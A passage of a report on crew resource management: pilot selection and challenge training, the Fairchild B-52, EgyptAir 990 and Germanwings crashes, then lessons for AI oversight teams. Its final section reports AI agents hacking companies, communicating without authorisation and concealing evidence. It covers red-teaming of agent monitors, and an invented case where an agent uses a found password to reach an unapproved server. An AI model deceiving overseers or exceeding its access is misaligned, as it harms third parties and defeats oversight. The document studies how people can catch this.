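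The 2026 analysis also found a correlation of 0.56 between voice and "psychological capital", which means an employee's confidence, hope, optimism and resilience. That is higher than the correlation for leadership, so the leader doesn't necessarily matter more than the person who speaks. But psychological capital isn't a fixed trait like extraversion, since confidence can grow with practice or shrink after a few months with a bad boss.

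Results for the working climate vary more. Psychological safety, the belief that one can speak up without being punished or humiliated, correlated at 0.55 with voice in *Why Am I Willing to Speak Up?* but at only 0.32 with raising problems in *I Would Speak Up to Live Up to Your Trust*, which measured safety first and voice later. In the first study, voice correlated at 0.29 with empowering leadership, well below the pooled figures for transformational leadership.

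Much of this research relies on questionnaires, which can inflate correlations when the same person rates both the boss and their own candour, since a cheerful person may rate both highly. The causation may also be reversed, because bosses may treat people better if they make useful suggestions. The experiment comparing encouraging and discouraging surgeons is stronger evidence that a senior's behaviour affects whether juniors speak up.

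### How much selection could achieve

The likely gain from selection depends on how many applicants the airline accepts and how well its test works. Suppose it hires the 30 per cent with the highest scores. If scores follow a bell curve, those people average 1.16 standard deviations above all applicants on the test. Their advantage in challenging captains is smaller, because the test is imperfect. If test scores and challenging correlate at r, the advantage is:

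gain = 1.16 × r

For r = 0.2, this gain is 0.23 of a standard deviation. If half of all applicants would challenge a captain in some situation, about 59 per cent of those hired would. That is a useful improvement, but about four in ten of those hired would still keep quiet.

Nobody has measured r for challenging a captain. Broad personality traits often have correlations of between 0.1 and 0.3 with specific behaviours at work, so 0.2 is a reasonable guess. The next table shows the gain, in standard deviations, for other values of r.

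| Correlation of test with challenging | Hire the top 50% | Hire the top 30% | Hire the top 10% | Hire the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.33 |

Improving a selection test's validity from 0.2 to 0.3 would gain an airline as much as tripling its applicants and hiring the top 10 per cent instead of the top 30. Improving the test would probably cost less. One way to do so may be to measure narrower traits than extraversion. *Development of a scale to measure intrapersonal factors influencing speaking up* mentions a study in which assertiveness and persistence predicted speaking up in acute care teams. Another candidate is proactive personality, a tendency to take the initiative and change things. Spitzmuller, Sin and colleagues combined 122 studies and found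 that more than half of the variation in it is unrelated to the five broad traits that most personality tests measure. Researchers disagree about whether it adds much to predictions of job performance.

All these gains assume that the airline ranks applicants only on their willingness to challenge, but a sensible airline would also select for other qualities. If it first took the top 30 per cent for flying aptitude and then the top 30 per cent of those for willingness to challenge, it would need about eleven applicants for every job, assuming the two scores are unrelated. When pilots are scarce, it may have to hire nearly everyone who is qualified, and then even an excellent test would make almost no difference.

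### Comparing selection with training

If a selection test correlates 0.2 with challenging and the top 30 per cent of applicants are hired, training does better than selection when it raises challenging by more than 0.23 of a standard deviation. O'Dea and colleagues' figure for training hospital teams, 1.25, is far higher, but it covers teamwork in general. In studies of challenging itself, Pian-Smith's residents improved after training, but Raemer's practising anaesthetists did not. According to *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions to improve psychological safety, speaking up and voice behaviour*, even the residents did worse than the researchers had hoped, although they had been told to expect chances to speak up.

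Whether training beats selection depends heavily on how fast the skill fades, as a calculation with invented fading rates shows. It assumes that a good course has an effect on challenge of 0.6, about half the figure for general teamwork, and that an annual refresher restores the effect in full. If the effect halves every year, it averages about 0.43 over the year, nearly twice the gain from selection. If it halves every three months, the average is about 0.20, slightly below selection. Without refreshers, even the slower-fading effect drops below the gain from selection after about 17 months.

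Stress could weaken the effect of training further. If people under strain return to their oldest habits, as in Weick's explanation of Tenerife, CRM may work least well in an emergency. Helmreich and colleagues shared this worry and suggested that crews practise the new behaviour until it is automatic, and then under pressure. Selection has an advantage here if the trait is stable, since a naturally blunt person has no habit of deference to return to.

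But selection is slow. If an airline replaces 5 per cent of its pilots each year, only a quarter of its pilots will have been selected with the new test after five years, and the average gain across all of them will be about 0.06. A course can reach everyone within a year, including current captains.

For first officers, training in a specific technique seems better than selection, provided that they rehearse it regularly. An airline whose course is only a set of slides might gain more from a mediocre hiring test. Selection would also be better if applicants' responses to a planted error in the hiring simulator turned out to have a correlation of 0.5 with their later behaviour and the airline accepted one applicant in ten. The gain would then be 0.88 standard deviations, more than the hypothetical course achieves even on its first day.

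### Choosing captains and checking everyone

The case for selection is stronger for captains, because one captain who punishes dissent can silence every first officer who flies with him. If the correlation between leadership and speaking up were entirely causal, a captain one standard deviation better at leadership would raise how much his crew speaks up by about 0.46 standard deviations, twice the gain from selecting first officers with a test whose validity is 0.2. The true effect is probably smaller, but the airline also knows far more about a pilot it is considering for command than about a job applicant.

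A personality questionnaire would still be a poor way to reject captains, because few captains punish dissent. Suppose 30 of an airline's 1,000 captains do, and a test identifies 80 per cent of them but also flags 10 per cent of the others. It would flag 24 captains who punish dissent and 97 who don't, so about four in five of those flagged would be flagged wrongly. If the airline acted only when a second, independent check of the same accuracy agreed, about two-thirds of the captains it acted against would be ones who punish dissent. Confidential reports from several first officers could serve as such checks, as long as the first officers aren't repeating the same rumour.

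A first officer has few juniors in the cockpit, so his record before promotion may not show how he will treat them as captain. An airline could make the first year as captain part of the selection and gather reports on how he responds when someone corrects him.

Regular assessment could support both training and selection by showing which pilots need more practice and which captains keep rejecting valid objections. Pilots also tend to practise what examiners check. Assessment works only if examiners are willing to give low marks. At one organisation that had trained its examiners less systematically, Helmreich and colleagues found that more than 60 per cent of ratings for overall effectiveness were "average" and 31 per cent "above average". One examiner gave the middle score to all 32 of his crews. Where a session added to the CRM seminar had taught examiners how to rate crews, nearly all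 of them used the full scale.

Examiners' beliefs also matter. At an organisation where many simulator instructors disagreed with what the CRM seminar taught, crews who had taken it got lower ratings than crews who had not. The instructors may have marked them down for doing what the seminar taught, or may have undone the training themselves. Helmreich and colleagues thought examiners and instructors might be the most important single influence on whether CRM works, so an airline that wants to select people for openness to challenge might start with its examiners and instructors.

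Pilots may also behave well only while someone is grading them, so Helmreich and colleagues place more trust in observers who ride along on ordinary flights, when nobody's licence is at stake. An airline could both plant an error in the simulator to see whether a first officer can challenge a captain and observe ordinary flights to see whether captains give anyone a chance to.

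## Does challenge training help when the person in charge means to break the rules?

CRM depends on the captain wanting to land safely, as even captains who listen badly normally do. A first officer who says "We're 20 knots fast" expects the captain to slow down once he understands, since the captain is on the aircraft too. That is a safe assumption on almost every airline flight, but there have been exceptions.

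### Errors, violations and intent to harm

A captain who makes an honest error has missed or misunderstood something, and a challenge can correct this. A captain who commits a violation knows the rule and breaks it anyway, perhaps to save time or show off, but still expects to land safely. A challenge gives him no new information, although it may embarrass him into stopping. A pilot who intends to crash wants the outcome a colleague would warn him about, so the warning gives him no reason to stop.

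A first officer often can't tell whether a captain is making a mistake or breaking a rule on purpose. The Karachi captain who said "we are comfortable" may have misjudged his height, or he may have known he was breaking the rule on unstable approaches and trusted his skill. The first officer can call "unstable, go around" without knowing the captain's motive, but the call protects only that flight. A captain who breaks rules on purpose may do it again with a less confident first officer.

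### The B-52 at Fairchild

On 24 June 1994, a B-52 bomber crew was rehearsing for an airshow at Fairchild Air Force Base in Washington State. Another aircraft was on the runway, so the crew broke off their landing. The pilot, Lieutenant Colonel Arthur "Bud" Holland, began a tight turn around the control tower at 250 feet. The bomber banked past 90 degrees, stalled and crashed, killing all four officers on board.

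Kern (1995), in *Darker Shades of Blue*, reconstructed the three years before the accident from testimony that 49 witnesses gave the accident board and from 11 interviews he conducted. The witnesses testified after four people had died, so juniors had a motive to remember their warnings as clear, and commanders to remember hearing less. Some of the accounts contradict each other, and Kern, an Air Force officer, thinks it highly likely that several officers lied.

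Holland ran the section responsible for flying standards in Fairchild's bomb wing. He had more than 5,200 flying hours and had passed all 31 of his check flights. Senior officers called him one of the best B-52 pilots they knew, while a former instructor testified that he broke regulations or exceeded limits "virtually every time he flew". Both descriptions could be accurate, because a pilot who chooses to break rules can follow them when an examiner is watching.

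At the 1991 airshow, Holland exceeded the aircraft's bank and pitch limits and flew over the crowd. Two months later, he flew past a ceremony at an estimated 100 to 200 feet. He exceeded the limits again at the 1992 and 1993 shows. Senior officers watched these displays but gave him at most an unrecorded reprimand. The wing had four commanders and three heads of flying operations between 1991 and 1994. Departing officers didn't tell their successors about earlier warnings, so each new commander treated Holland as if he had a clean record.

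The crew's most determined challenge came on 10 March 1994, on a flight to the Yakima bombing range, where the minimum altitude was 500 feet. A photograph shows the bomber crossing a ridge at less than 30 feet. The copilot, Captain Eric Jones, told Holland that he was breaking the rules. When that failed, Jones pretended to be ill, and Holland climbed briefly. Jones then said he needed practice and flew a few passes himself.

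When Holland took over again, he descended to 50 feet and headed for a ridge. Jones repeatedly told him to climb and finally pulled back on the controls himself. Crew members variously estimated that they cleared the ridge by 3 to 15 feet. The two navigators were shouting at Holland, who laughed.

Jones had gone through every stage of a graded challenge, including taking control, and he may well have saved the aircraft. The next day he told the squadron's operations officer that he would never fly with Holland again, even if it ended his career as an Air Force pilot. The officer replied that several other pilots had already said the same.

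The squadron commander, Lieutenant Colonel Mark McGeehan, asked Colonel William Pellerin, the head of flying operations, to ground Holland. Holland told Pellerin he had been showing junior crew what the aircraft could do. Pellerin gave him a verbal reprimand and let him keep flying. Pellerin did not watch the video of the flight, ask previous commanders about Holland, or tell the wing commander, Colonel William Brooks.

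McGeehan then decided that his crews would fly with Holland only if he was on board too. When one of the squadron's navigators refused to fly in the airshow with Holland, its senior navigator, Lieutenant Colonel Ken Huston, took the job. McGeehan and Huston both died in the crash. According to Time's *WAY, WAY OFF IN THE WILD BLUE YONDER*, both men were aboard because their subordinates feared flying with Holland.

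### What challenge training could have changed

A steep authority gradient doesn't explain the last flight. The copilot, McGeehan, commanded the squadron, and the safety observer was the wing's vice commander, a full colonel who outranked Holland. A few weeks earlier, Holland had said that someone senior might fly with him in the show, but added, "I'm the boss in the air". There is no evidence that either officer tried to stop the final turn, so a challenge might have helped. But it would have had to come early, because a B-52 that stalls at 250 feet has almost no room to recover. McGeehan could also have objected before take-off, since the planned display already broke regulations. The vice commander didn't have that chance, because he joined the flight at short notice and missed the briefing.

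Training might have made more difference on a 1993 mission near Guam. Holland flew too close to another B-52 so that his crew could take photographs, and let a crew member film from inside the bomb bay as live bombs fell. Crew members testified that Holland said the wing commander had told him to do whatever he needed to get good pictures. The wing commander denied this. A crew used to questioning their captain might have asked for confirmation before taking part.

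Challenge training would have done less for people who watched the airshows and said nothing. They knew the displays broke the rules, but saw no point in telling commanders who had also watched them. One pilot said the wing staff's inaction in 1991 had given Holland "a license to steal".

Fairchild's commanders needed training more than its juniors did. A squadron commander gave Pellerin a precise request, with video to support it. Pellerin was also on board for the first airshow rehearsal on 17 June, when Holland repeatedly exceeded the limits Brooks had set. Pellerin told Brooks that the display was "well within parameters". Brooks had seen part of the flight and remarked that Holland was too low and banking too hard, but took no action. A course in listening to subordinates might have taught Pellerin to check the evidence, but it might not have overcome his admiration for Holland.

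A military judge later told Pellerin that he had "developed a blind spot" about Holland. The Spokesman-Review's *Air Force Reprimands, Fines Colonel* (1995) reports that Pellerin's sentence was a reprimand and a $7,500 fine. The prosecutor blamed the breakdown on Pellerin, not the Air Force. That claim is hard to reconcile with Kern's account, in which a series of commanders had watched Holland break the rules since 1991. The Air Force charged neither Brooks nor the previous wing commander.

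Bringhurst and Palombi's *Toxic Senior Military Leaders in the Cockpit* draws on Kern's study. It recommends screening future pilots better, training crews and senior leaders to deal with abusive pilots, and anonymous reporting. Anonymous reports to Fairchild's own commanders would have achieved little, because they had seen the violations themselves. Reports to someone outside the base might have worked better.

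### EgyptAir 990

EgyptAir flight 990, a Boeing 767 flying from New York to Cairo, crashed into the Atlantic on 31 October 1999, killing all 217 people on board. The captain had left the cockpit, and the relief first officer was presumably alone at the controls, according to a summary by the reference publisher EBSCO. The NTSB concluded that his control inputs caused the crash, but the newspaper Dawn quotes the board as saying that it had reached no conclusion about his intent or motive.

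Egypt's investigators disagreed. They thought a plausible cause was a double failure in the actuators that move the elevators (the tail surfaces that raise and lower the nose), though they could not confirm it. Learmount notes in *The Egyptians and the Americans will never agree on EgyptAir 990* that the two sides agreed only on the aircraft's flight path.

The NTSB's account of what moved the controls seems better supported, because its investigation found no evidence of a mechanical failure. But the NTSB did not establish that the first officer meant to crash. Even if he did, he was probably alone in the cockpit when he began, with nobody there to challenge him.

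### Germanwings 9525

On 24 March 2015, Germanwings flight 9525, an Airbus A320, was flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf with 150 people on board. France's air accident investigation bureau, the BEA, found that the first officer waited until he was alone in the cockpit and then deliberately flew the aircraft into the ground. Less than half a minute after the cockpit door closed behind the captain, the first officer changed the autopilot's target altitude from 38,000 feet to 100 feet.

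About four minutes later, someone sounded the buzzer to request entry. The first officer kept the door locked and ignored knocking, calls on the cabin interphone and eleven calls from the Marseille control centre. Airlines had strengthened cockpit doors after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and violent blows did not break this one down. The aircraft hit a mountainside ten minutes after the descent began.

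In both crashes the captain had left the cockpit, so neither involved a junior objecting to a captain's decision. The Germanwings captain's legal authority was useless because he couldn't get through the door. Colleagues couldn't easily have raised the alarm beforehand either, as none of the pilots who had recently flown with the Germanwings first officer reported any concern about his behaviour.

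His doctors knew more, and two weeks before the crash one of them diagnosed a possible psychosis and recommended psychiatric hospital treatment. Neither this doctor nor the first officer's psychiatrist told the aviation authorities, and the first officer didn't send his employer all his sick notes. German doctors who broke confidentiality could face up to a year in prison. The law allowed exceptions to avert an imminent danger, but the BEA found that doctors in many countries were cautious because "imminent danger" had no formal definition. In Canada, Israel and Norway, doctors had to report such a danger.

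The first officer also had reasons not to report his illness. He had borrowed about 41,000 euros for his training, and had no insurance against losing his future income if he became unfit to fly. The BEA contrasts this with the French nuclear industry, where employees who become unfit for their job can move to another without losing pay. His illness may also have impaired his judgement.

Medical checks matter more when a pilot might crash deliberately, because the second pilot is then a weaker safeguard. Aviation doctors commonly accept a risk of about 1 per cent a year that a pilot will be incapacitated, assuming the other pilot can take over. The BEA argues that the limit for a mental disorder that could lead to a deliberate crash should be at least a hundred times lower, at 0.01 per cent. It admits that this may be hard to achieve. Psychiatrists can't predict sudden psychosis, and a patient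 can hide symptoms.

### The two-person cockpit rule

Requiring two people in the cockpit at all times could help even when a pilot's illness has not been diagnosed. When one pilot leaves, a flight attendant or other authorised person comes in and can open the door if the remaining pilot collapses or refuses to let the other back in. The BEA also thought that another person's presence might interrupt a suicidal pilot's narrowed thinking. But some pilots had crashed deliberately with another pilot beside them, so the rule could make such a crash harder but not impossible.

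According to its bulletin *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency recommended three days after the Germanwings crash that airlines always keep two authorised people in the cockpit. In July 2016 it instead told them to assess the risks and decide for themselves. German airlines then dropped the two-person rule, effective June 2017 according to McCarthy's *Germany Erases Two-Person Cockpit Requirement* (2017). The news site Ynetnews reports that they had concluded the rule didn't make flying safer, and that opening the door often and predictably created a security risk.

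EASA restored its recommendation on 18 May 2026. The practice is still not mandatory in Europe, as it is in the United States, China and Japan, and an airline can show its regulator that other measures are equally safe. EASA's main concern now is a pilot who falls ill while alone, and it says that deliberate acts remain very rare. EASA also says that experience with the rule shows no new risks that outweigh the danger of a pilot being locked out. Its bulletin gives no figures.

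The new advice also includes some CRM training. Cabin crew who do this job should learn how to communicate in the cockpit, avoid distracting the pilot and respond to obvious incapacitation. They don't have to judge the flying or argue with the pilot. In another case like Germanwings, where the co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit, the most useful thing they could do would be to open the door.

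### What it takes to refuse

Practice in objecting makes it easier to speak up, but a person who refuses to go along with a violation also needs a rule to cite. Jones could cite the 500-foot minimum at Yakima, while the doctors who treated the Germanwings first officer had only the vague standard of imminent danger.

Someone outside the chain of command also has to be able to act on the refusal. McGeehan's request went to Pellerin, whose decision was final. A flight surgeon then reported a crew member's fears to the wing's safety chief, who replied that Holland was a good pilot and had done the manoeuvres before. The safety chief worked for the same wing, so this was not an independent review.

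People who refuse need protection afterwards as well. One crew member from the Guam mission testified that McGeehan's predecessor as squadron commander had used the video to blackmail him into taking a desk job; the predecessor denied this. The crew member went to a military lawyer on the base, who told him he couldn't win. McGeehan later barred his crews from flying with Holland unless he flew too, so they didn't have to choose between their careers and their safety, but this put McGeehan himself in danger. The BEA proposed giving doctors clear guidance on reporting and freeing them from legal risk.

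### Do habits of objecting carry over?

Practice at challenging honest mistakes might still help against deliberate rule-breaking. The two often look alike at first, so a first officer may have started objecting before he realises that the captain is breaking the rules on purpose. He may also find it easier to say "I have control" to a captain who is showing off if he has said it many times in a simulator. Jones's behaviour at Yakima fits this, since he objected in the air and then refused to fly with Holland again. But Kern doesn't say how much CRM training Jones had received, and nearly hitting a ridge might have been enough to make him refuse.

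The experiments give little support for such a broad effect. Neither Raemer and colleagues' workshop nor the exercise about responsibility in the plank experiment got people to speak up more. The simulations in which obstetricians committed planned lapses of professionalism come closer to deliberate rule-breaking, but they didn't test whether training would change how juniors responded. Spangdahlem Air Base's commentary *Bystander intervention* uses Holland's case to encourage people to step in when they see risky behaviour. The advice is sensible, but the case doesn't show that practising in one setting makes people intervene in another.

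There is better evidence from Fairchild that rule-breaking spread. One young pilot copied Holland's steep climb at an airshow in Canada, and his navigator said the plane slowed to 70 knots, far too slow for a B-52 to keep flying. Another pilot copied one of Holland's low, steep turns at Roswell, New Mexico, and the commander there grounded him.

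## Could the same training work for teams that oversee AI?

An AI oversight team monitors, approves, restricts or stops the training or operation of an AI system. A junior member may see the system do something it shouldn't while a senior colleague wants to keep going, much as a first officer may watch a captain continue a bad approach. But the AI system can also be wrong or mislead both of them.

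### Who does the overseeing

Much of this work happens inside AI companies. Evaluators test what a model can do and whether its safeguards hold, often by red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make it misbehave. Monitoring staff watch for signs that AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, are exceeding their permissions. Managers and committees decide whether to continue a training run and whether to release the model to the public. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), OpenAI agreed, to get permission to restructure, that its directors would consider only the company's mission when deciding on safety and security.

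In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked into companies, communicated with each other without authorisation and tried to hide what they had done, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The most serious attack was on Hugging Face, a hub for sharing AI models. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place outside evaluators inside his company, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that these evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's. They can observe models during training, talk to staff and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments.

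METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, was the first to get such access. By mid-October, six of its employees had office space, company hardware and access to internal systems at Anthropic, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks and incidents, but it can demand narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public.

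OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers. Transluce will examine the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse the models' inner workings. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the work but argues that it falls well short of Altman's pledge. The engagements are short, the evaluators can't read the company's internal chat, and none of the four has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

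An outside evaluator may also have reasons to go easy on a company. Anthropic is paying its first partner, Accenture, directly for its work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the two already run a joint business group. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that more than 100 AI researchers signed a letter saying evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. METR takes no money from AI companies, though critics have questioned its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

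### What they may have to challenge

CRM was designed for cases where a superior makes a mistaken decision. For example, a manager may let an AI agent continue because he wrongly believes that someone approved its access to a server. A junior who shows him that the server isn't on the approved list gives him information he lacked, and he has every reason to use it.

A wrongful order is different because a manager who tells the junior to leave the incident out of a report already knows what happened. Practice may help the junior refuse, but a clearer warning won't change the manager's mind if he doesn't care about the rule, as with the B-52 pilot at Fairchild.

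An overseer may also need to challenge the AI system's own output, such as an agent's statement that it stayed within its permissions. Rank matters less here, since contradicting a model doesn't put a promotion at risk. The more likely problem is that the overseer accepts a plausible answer without checking it, especially late in a shift with hundreds of logs to read. Assertiveness training won't help much with that. She needs time, access to the underlying records and a habit of looking at them.

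### How the conditions compare with a cockpit

| Condition | In an airliner | In an AI oversight team | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared physical danger | Both pilots are aboard | The harm may fall on outsiders, perhaps much later | Mostly absent |
| Limits that trigger a callout | Speeds, heights and the stable-approach rule | Lists of permitted actions and systems | Could be built for actions, but hard for a model's aims |
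| Fast feedback | Instruments show most deviations within seconds | Logs show some actions at once, but a model may hide others | Holds in part |
| Authority to stop | Either pilot can take the controls | Depends on what the company allows | Could be built |
| Rehearsal | Simulators | Planted incidents on a test system | Could be built |
| Recurrent checks | Regular tests of licensed pilots | Outsiders review models, monitors and reports | Could be built for staff |
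| Protected reporting | Confidential schemes, with uneven protection from reprisals | Some legal protection, but unclear limits on sharing information | Holds in part |

The lack of shared danger may be the hardest difference to fix. A captain who ignores a warning about a hill risks his own life, whereas a manager who ignores a warning about an agent may be risking another company's servers. Some AI researchers think everyone is in danger. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, says one of the three had posted that AI was more than 10 per cent likely to kill all humans. But a distant danger shared with eight billion people puts less pressure on a manager than a result due tonight, so an AI company's rules have to give managers another reason to listen to warnings.

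Some of an agent's behaviour is easy to write limits for. A company can list the servers an agent may use, the files it may change and the amount it may spend, and a monitor can call out a breach as mechanically as a first officer calls "speed". There is no comparable limit for detecting whether a model is deceiving its developers. A monitor who suspects deception is more like a pilot who feels that something is wrong but can't name a procedure that anyone has broken.

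Feedback is fast only if the records are accurate and complete. METR argues that because AI agents have begun to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, companies should protect their monitoring tools as security-critical infrastructure. First officers don't have to check their instruments for deliberate deception. Evaluators can also be unable to confirm what happens after they raise a problem. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes how the UK's AI Security Institute found a way round that model's safeguards in six hours of expert testing. OpenAI says it fixed the weakness, but the institute couldn't verify that the final version was safe.

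A company could give every monitor, whatever their rank, a software control that pauses an AI agent and revokes its passwords. Embedded evaluators are in a weaker position. The terms that Reuters and thezvi describe cover what these outsiders may see and publish, but don't mention any power to halt anything. An evaluator who can only publish may deter bad decisions but can't stop a running agent.

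Rehearsal should be cheaper than in aviation, because a test copy of a monitoring system costs less than a full-flight simulator. In one partial rehearsal, an employee from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and found several new weaknesses. METR had done a similar exercise at Anthropic in March. Both exercises tested the monitoring system. To test the team as well, a company could plant a forbidden action in an ordinary shift, have the manager ask for the run to continue, and record what whoever is monitoring the run does.

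The same exercise could become a recurrent check. Unlike pilots, AI monitors don't need a licence, and no examiner observes them every year. METR has reviewed parts of Anthropic's February and August risk reports, but a sound report doesn't establish that a particular monitor would stop a particular run.

### When speaking up means sharing secrets

A first officer can say "go around" without revealing anything confidential, but an AI researcher who raises a concern with an outside evaluator may have to describe an unreleased model. The company can then object to the disclosure without objecting to the concern. This distinction was central to a dispute at OpenAI in the autumn of 2026.

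Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In a post reprinted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites ‘significant breach of trust’* (2026), he wrote that the company said it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR but gave no details. He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said the company implied he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied.

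OpenAI said the three researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. In its statement, quoted at length in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company also mentioned a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their letter, but didn't say what it was.

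The public record doesn't settle who is right. Korbak had recently posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy to be allowed to say so, which is some evidence that the company tolerated blunt criticism. But a company can tolerate criticism on social media and still punish an employee for helping an outsider document a problem. In the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the researchers say they fear that the firings have discouraged open disagreement. The firings could have that effect even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because colleagues who can't tell cooperation from leaking will tend to share less.

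The law gives some protection to people who report concerns. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against staff who manage critical safety risks and report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. In the EU, the general whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. The California act doesn't list nonprofits such as METR as recipients, so someone who reports the same concern to an embedded evaluator must rely on the company's permission or another law for protection.

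The evaluators' contracts also limit what they can report. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI's staff unless the company confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. This protects OpenAI from rumours, but a monitor's account of being overruled could stay private unless the logs confirm it. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would at least let a junior employee talk without her manager listening.

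### Proposals to treat AI as part of the crew

Most direct links between CRM and AI concern how people and machines should work together. *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)*, a 2018 NASA paper by Shively, Lachter and colleagues, proposes that automation should behave like a good crew member. It describes a design but reports no experiment.

Their main tool is the "working agreement", a written division of duties between the person and the machine. For example, an automated system may follow a route by itself until it detects a hazard, and must then ask the pilot whether to continue. The agreement also sets a threshold for when the system should alert the person. Without one, it might suggest a new route every time the wind shifted slightly.

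Information has to flow both ways between the pilot and the automation. In a medical emergency, the pilot may know which airport has the better hospital nearby, while the automation can calculate the fuel needed to reach each one. Shively and colleagues also borrow a routine in which one crew member announces an action, another verifies it, and both monitor the result. They assume that automation won't be afraid to object, so the remaining problem is getting the human to listen. They wonder what a machine could use in place of a touch on the shoulder to get a person's attention.

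Working agreements would suit AI oversight well, because a list of permitted actions gives a junior something definite to cite. The announce-and-verify routine is also useful, provided that someone checks the agent's actions in a separate log. Otherwise, an agent could announce one thing and do another without being caught. Shively and colleagues were mainly concerned with automation that is brittle or lacks information. They also considered deliberate wrongdoing by the pilot, and suggest that the automation might take control in extreme cases. At an AI company, however, the system that would take control may be the one that needs oversight.

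Pollitt and colleagues expect more AI in cockpits to worsen automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer over other evidence. They want CRM to teach crews to challenge and verify what an AI system tells them. They also describe a proposal by Takacs and others for an "AI-CRM" framework, in which AI would handle most monitoring and routine work and count as a full teammate. These two aims partly conflict, because people give a trusted teammate the benefit of the doubt, and a pilot who learns to regard the computer as a colleague might question it less.

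Software developers have made similar suggestions. Caimito's *Crew Resource Management for AI Pairing* (2026) recommends standard callouts when an AI agent changes login systems or moves data. It argues that fast output leaves people less time to notice that the agent has drifted from its task, and that a required pause restores some of that time. The recommendation is sensible, but it rests on one practitioner's opinion, not data.

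### Can people learn to rely on AI less?

Some experiments have tested whether training or better design makes people check a machine's advice. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues compared two-person crews with people working alone, all using automated aids that sometimes failed, and found that the crews did no better. Training about automation bias reduced how often people followed a wrong instruction, but not how often they missed a problem because the aid did not flag it.

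That result is discouraging for AI monitors, who often depend on an automated filter to choose which logs they read. Training may help a monitor reject a false statement in front of her, but when the filter misses a problem, she sees no statement to reject. To find the problem, she would have to search some of the logs that the filter passed as safe.

Changing the order of work may help more. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested 199 people on designs that made them think before accepting AI advice, for instance by having them decide first. These designs reduced over-reliance more than explaining the advice did. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, so a company that chose tools by staff preference might choose badly. An AI company could have a monitor record her own judgement of a log before she reads an AI summary of it.

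When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other biometric data, the EU's AI Act instead requires two people with suitable competence, training and authority to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. The rule will apply from 2 December 2027, after legislators agreed in 2026 to delay it.

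How much a second person helps depends on whether that person really checks. Suppose each checker wrongly accepts 10 per cent of false matches. If the two work independently, they both accept only 1 per cent of false matches. If the second checker copies the first half the time, that rises to 5.5 per cent. Both may also accept the same false match because the photograph is poor, which would raise the rate further. A junior who always confirms what her boss has approved adds no safety, so a two-person rule needs either some training in disagreement or a system that hides the first answer.

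### An invented example

Suppose a company is running an AI agent for 30 hours to improve some software. The agent is allowed only to edit files in one code repository and run tests. Twenty hours in, a junior monitor sees that the agent has found a password in an old file and used it to log in to another team's storage server. The monitor tells the run's manager, who replies that the agent is probably only reading and that he needs the results tonight.

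She could use the four steps of a graded challenge:

| Step | What the monitor says | When she moves up |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | "The agent has logged in to the storage server. Who approved that?" | Nobody can point to an approval |
| Alert | "It's using a password it found. It could copy or delete another team's data." | The manager agrees but leaves it running |
| Challenge | "This is outside its permitted scope. We need to pause it and cancel the password." | The manager refuses or delays |
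| Emergency warning | "I'm pausing it now and reporting the login." | She acts without waiting for an answer |

If the manager takes three minutes to answer each of the monitor's first three messages, nine minutes pass before the monitor pauses the agent. At one action every two seconds, the agent takes 270 actions in that time. Pausing it for 20 minutes would lengthen the 30-hour run by about 1 per cent. The monitor should therefore pause first and argue afterwards. Pilots can't do this because an aircraft has to keep flying while the crew talk.

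The company should have written the stop condition before the run began: "If the agent logs in to any system that isn't on the approved list, the monitor pauses the agent at once and cancels its passwords. Only a safety manager from outside the project may restart it, after reading the logs." The monitor then only has to check a login against the list, without proving that the agent meant harm or that her manager is careless.

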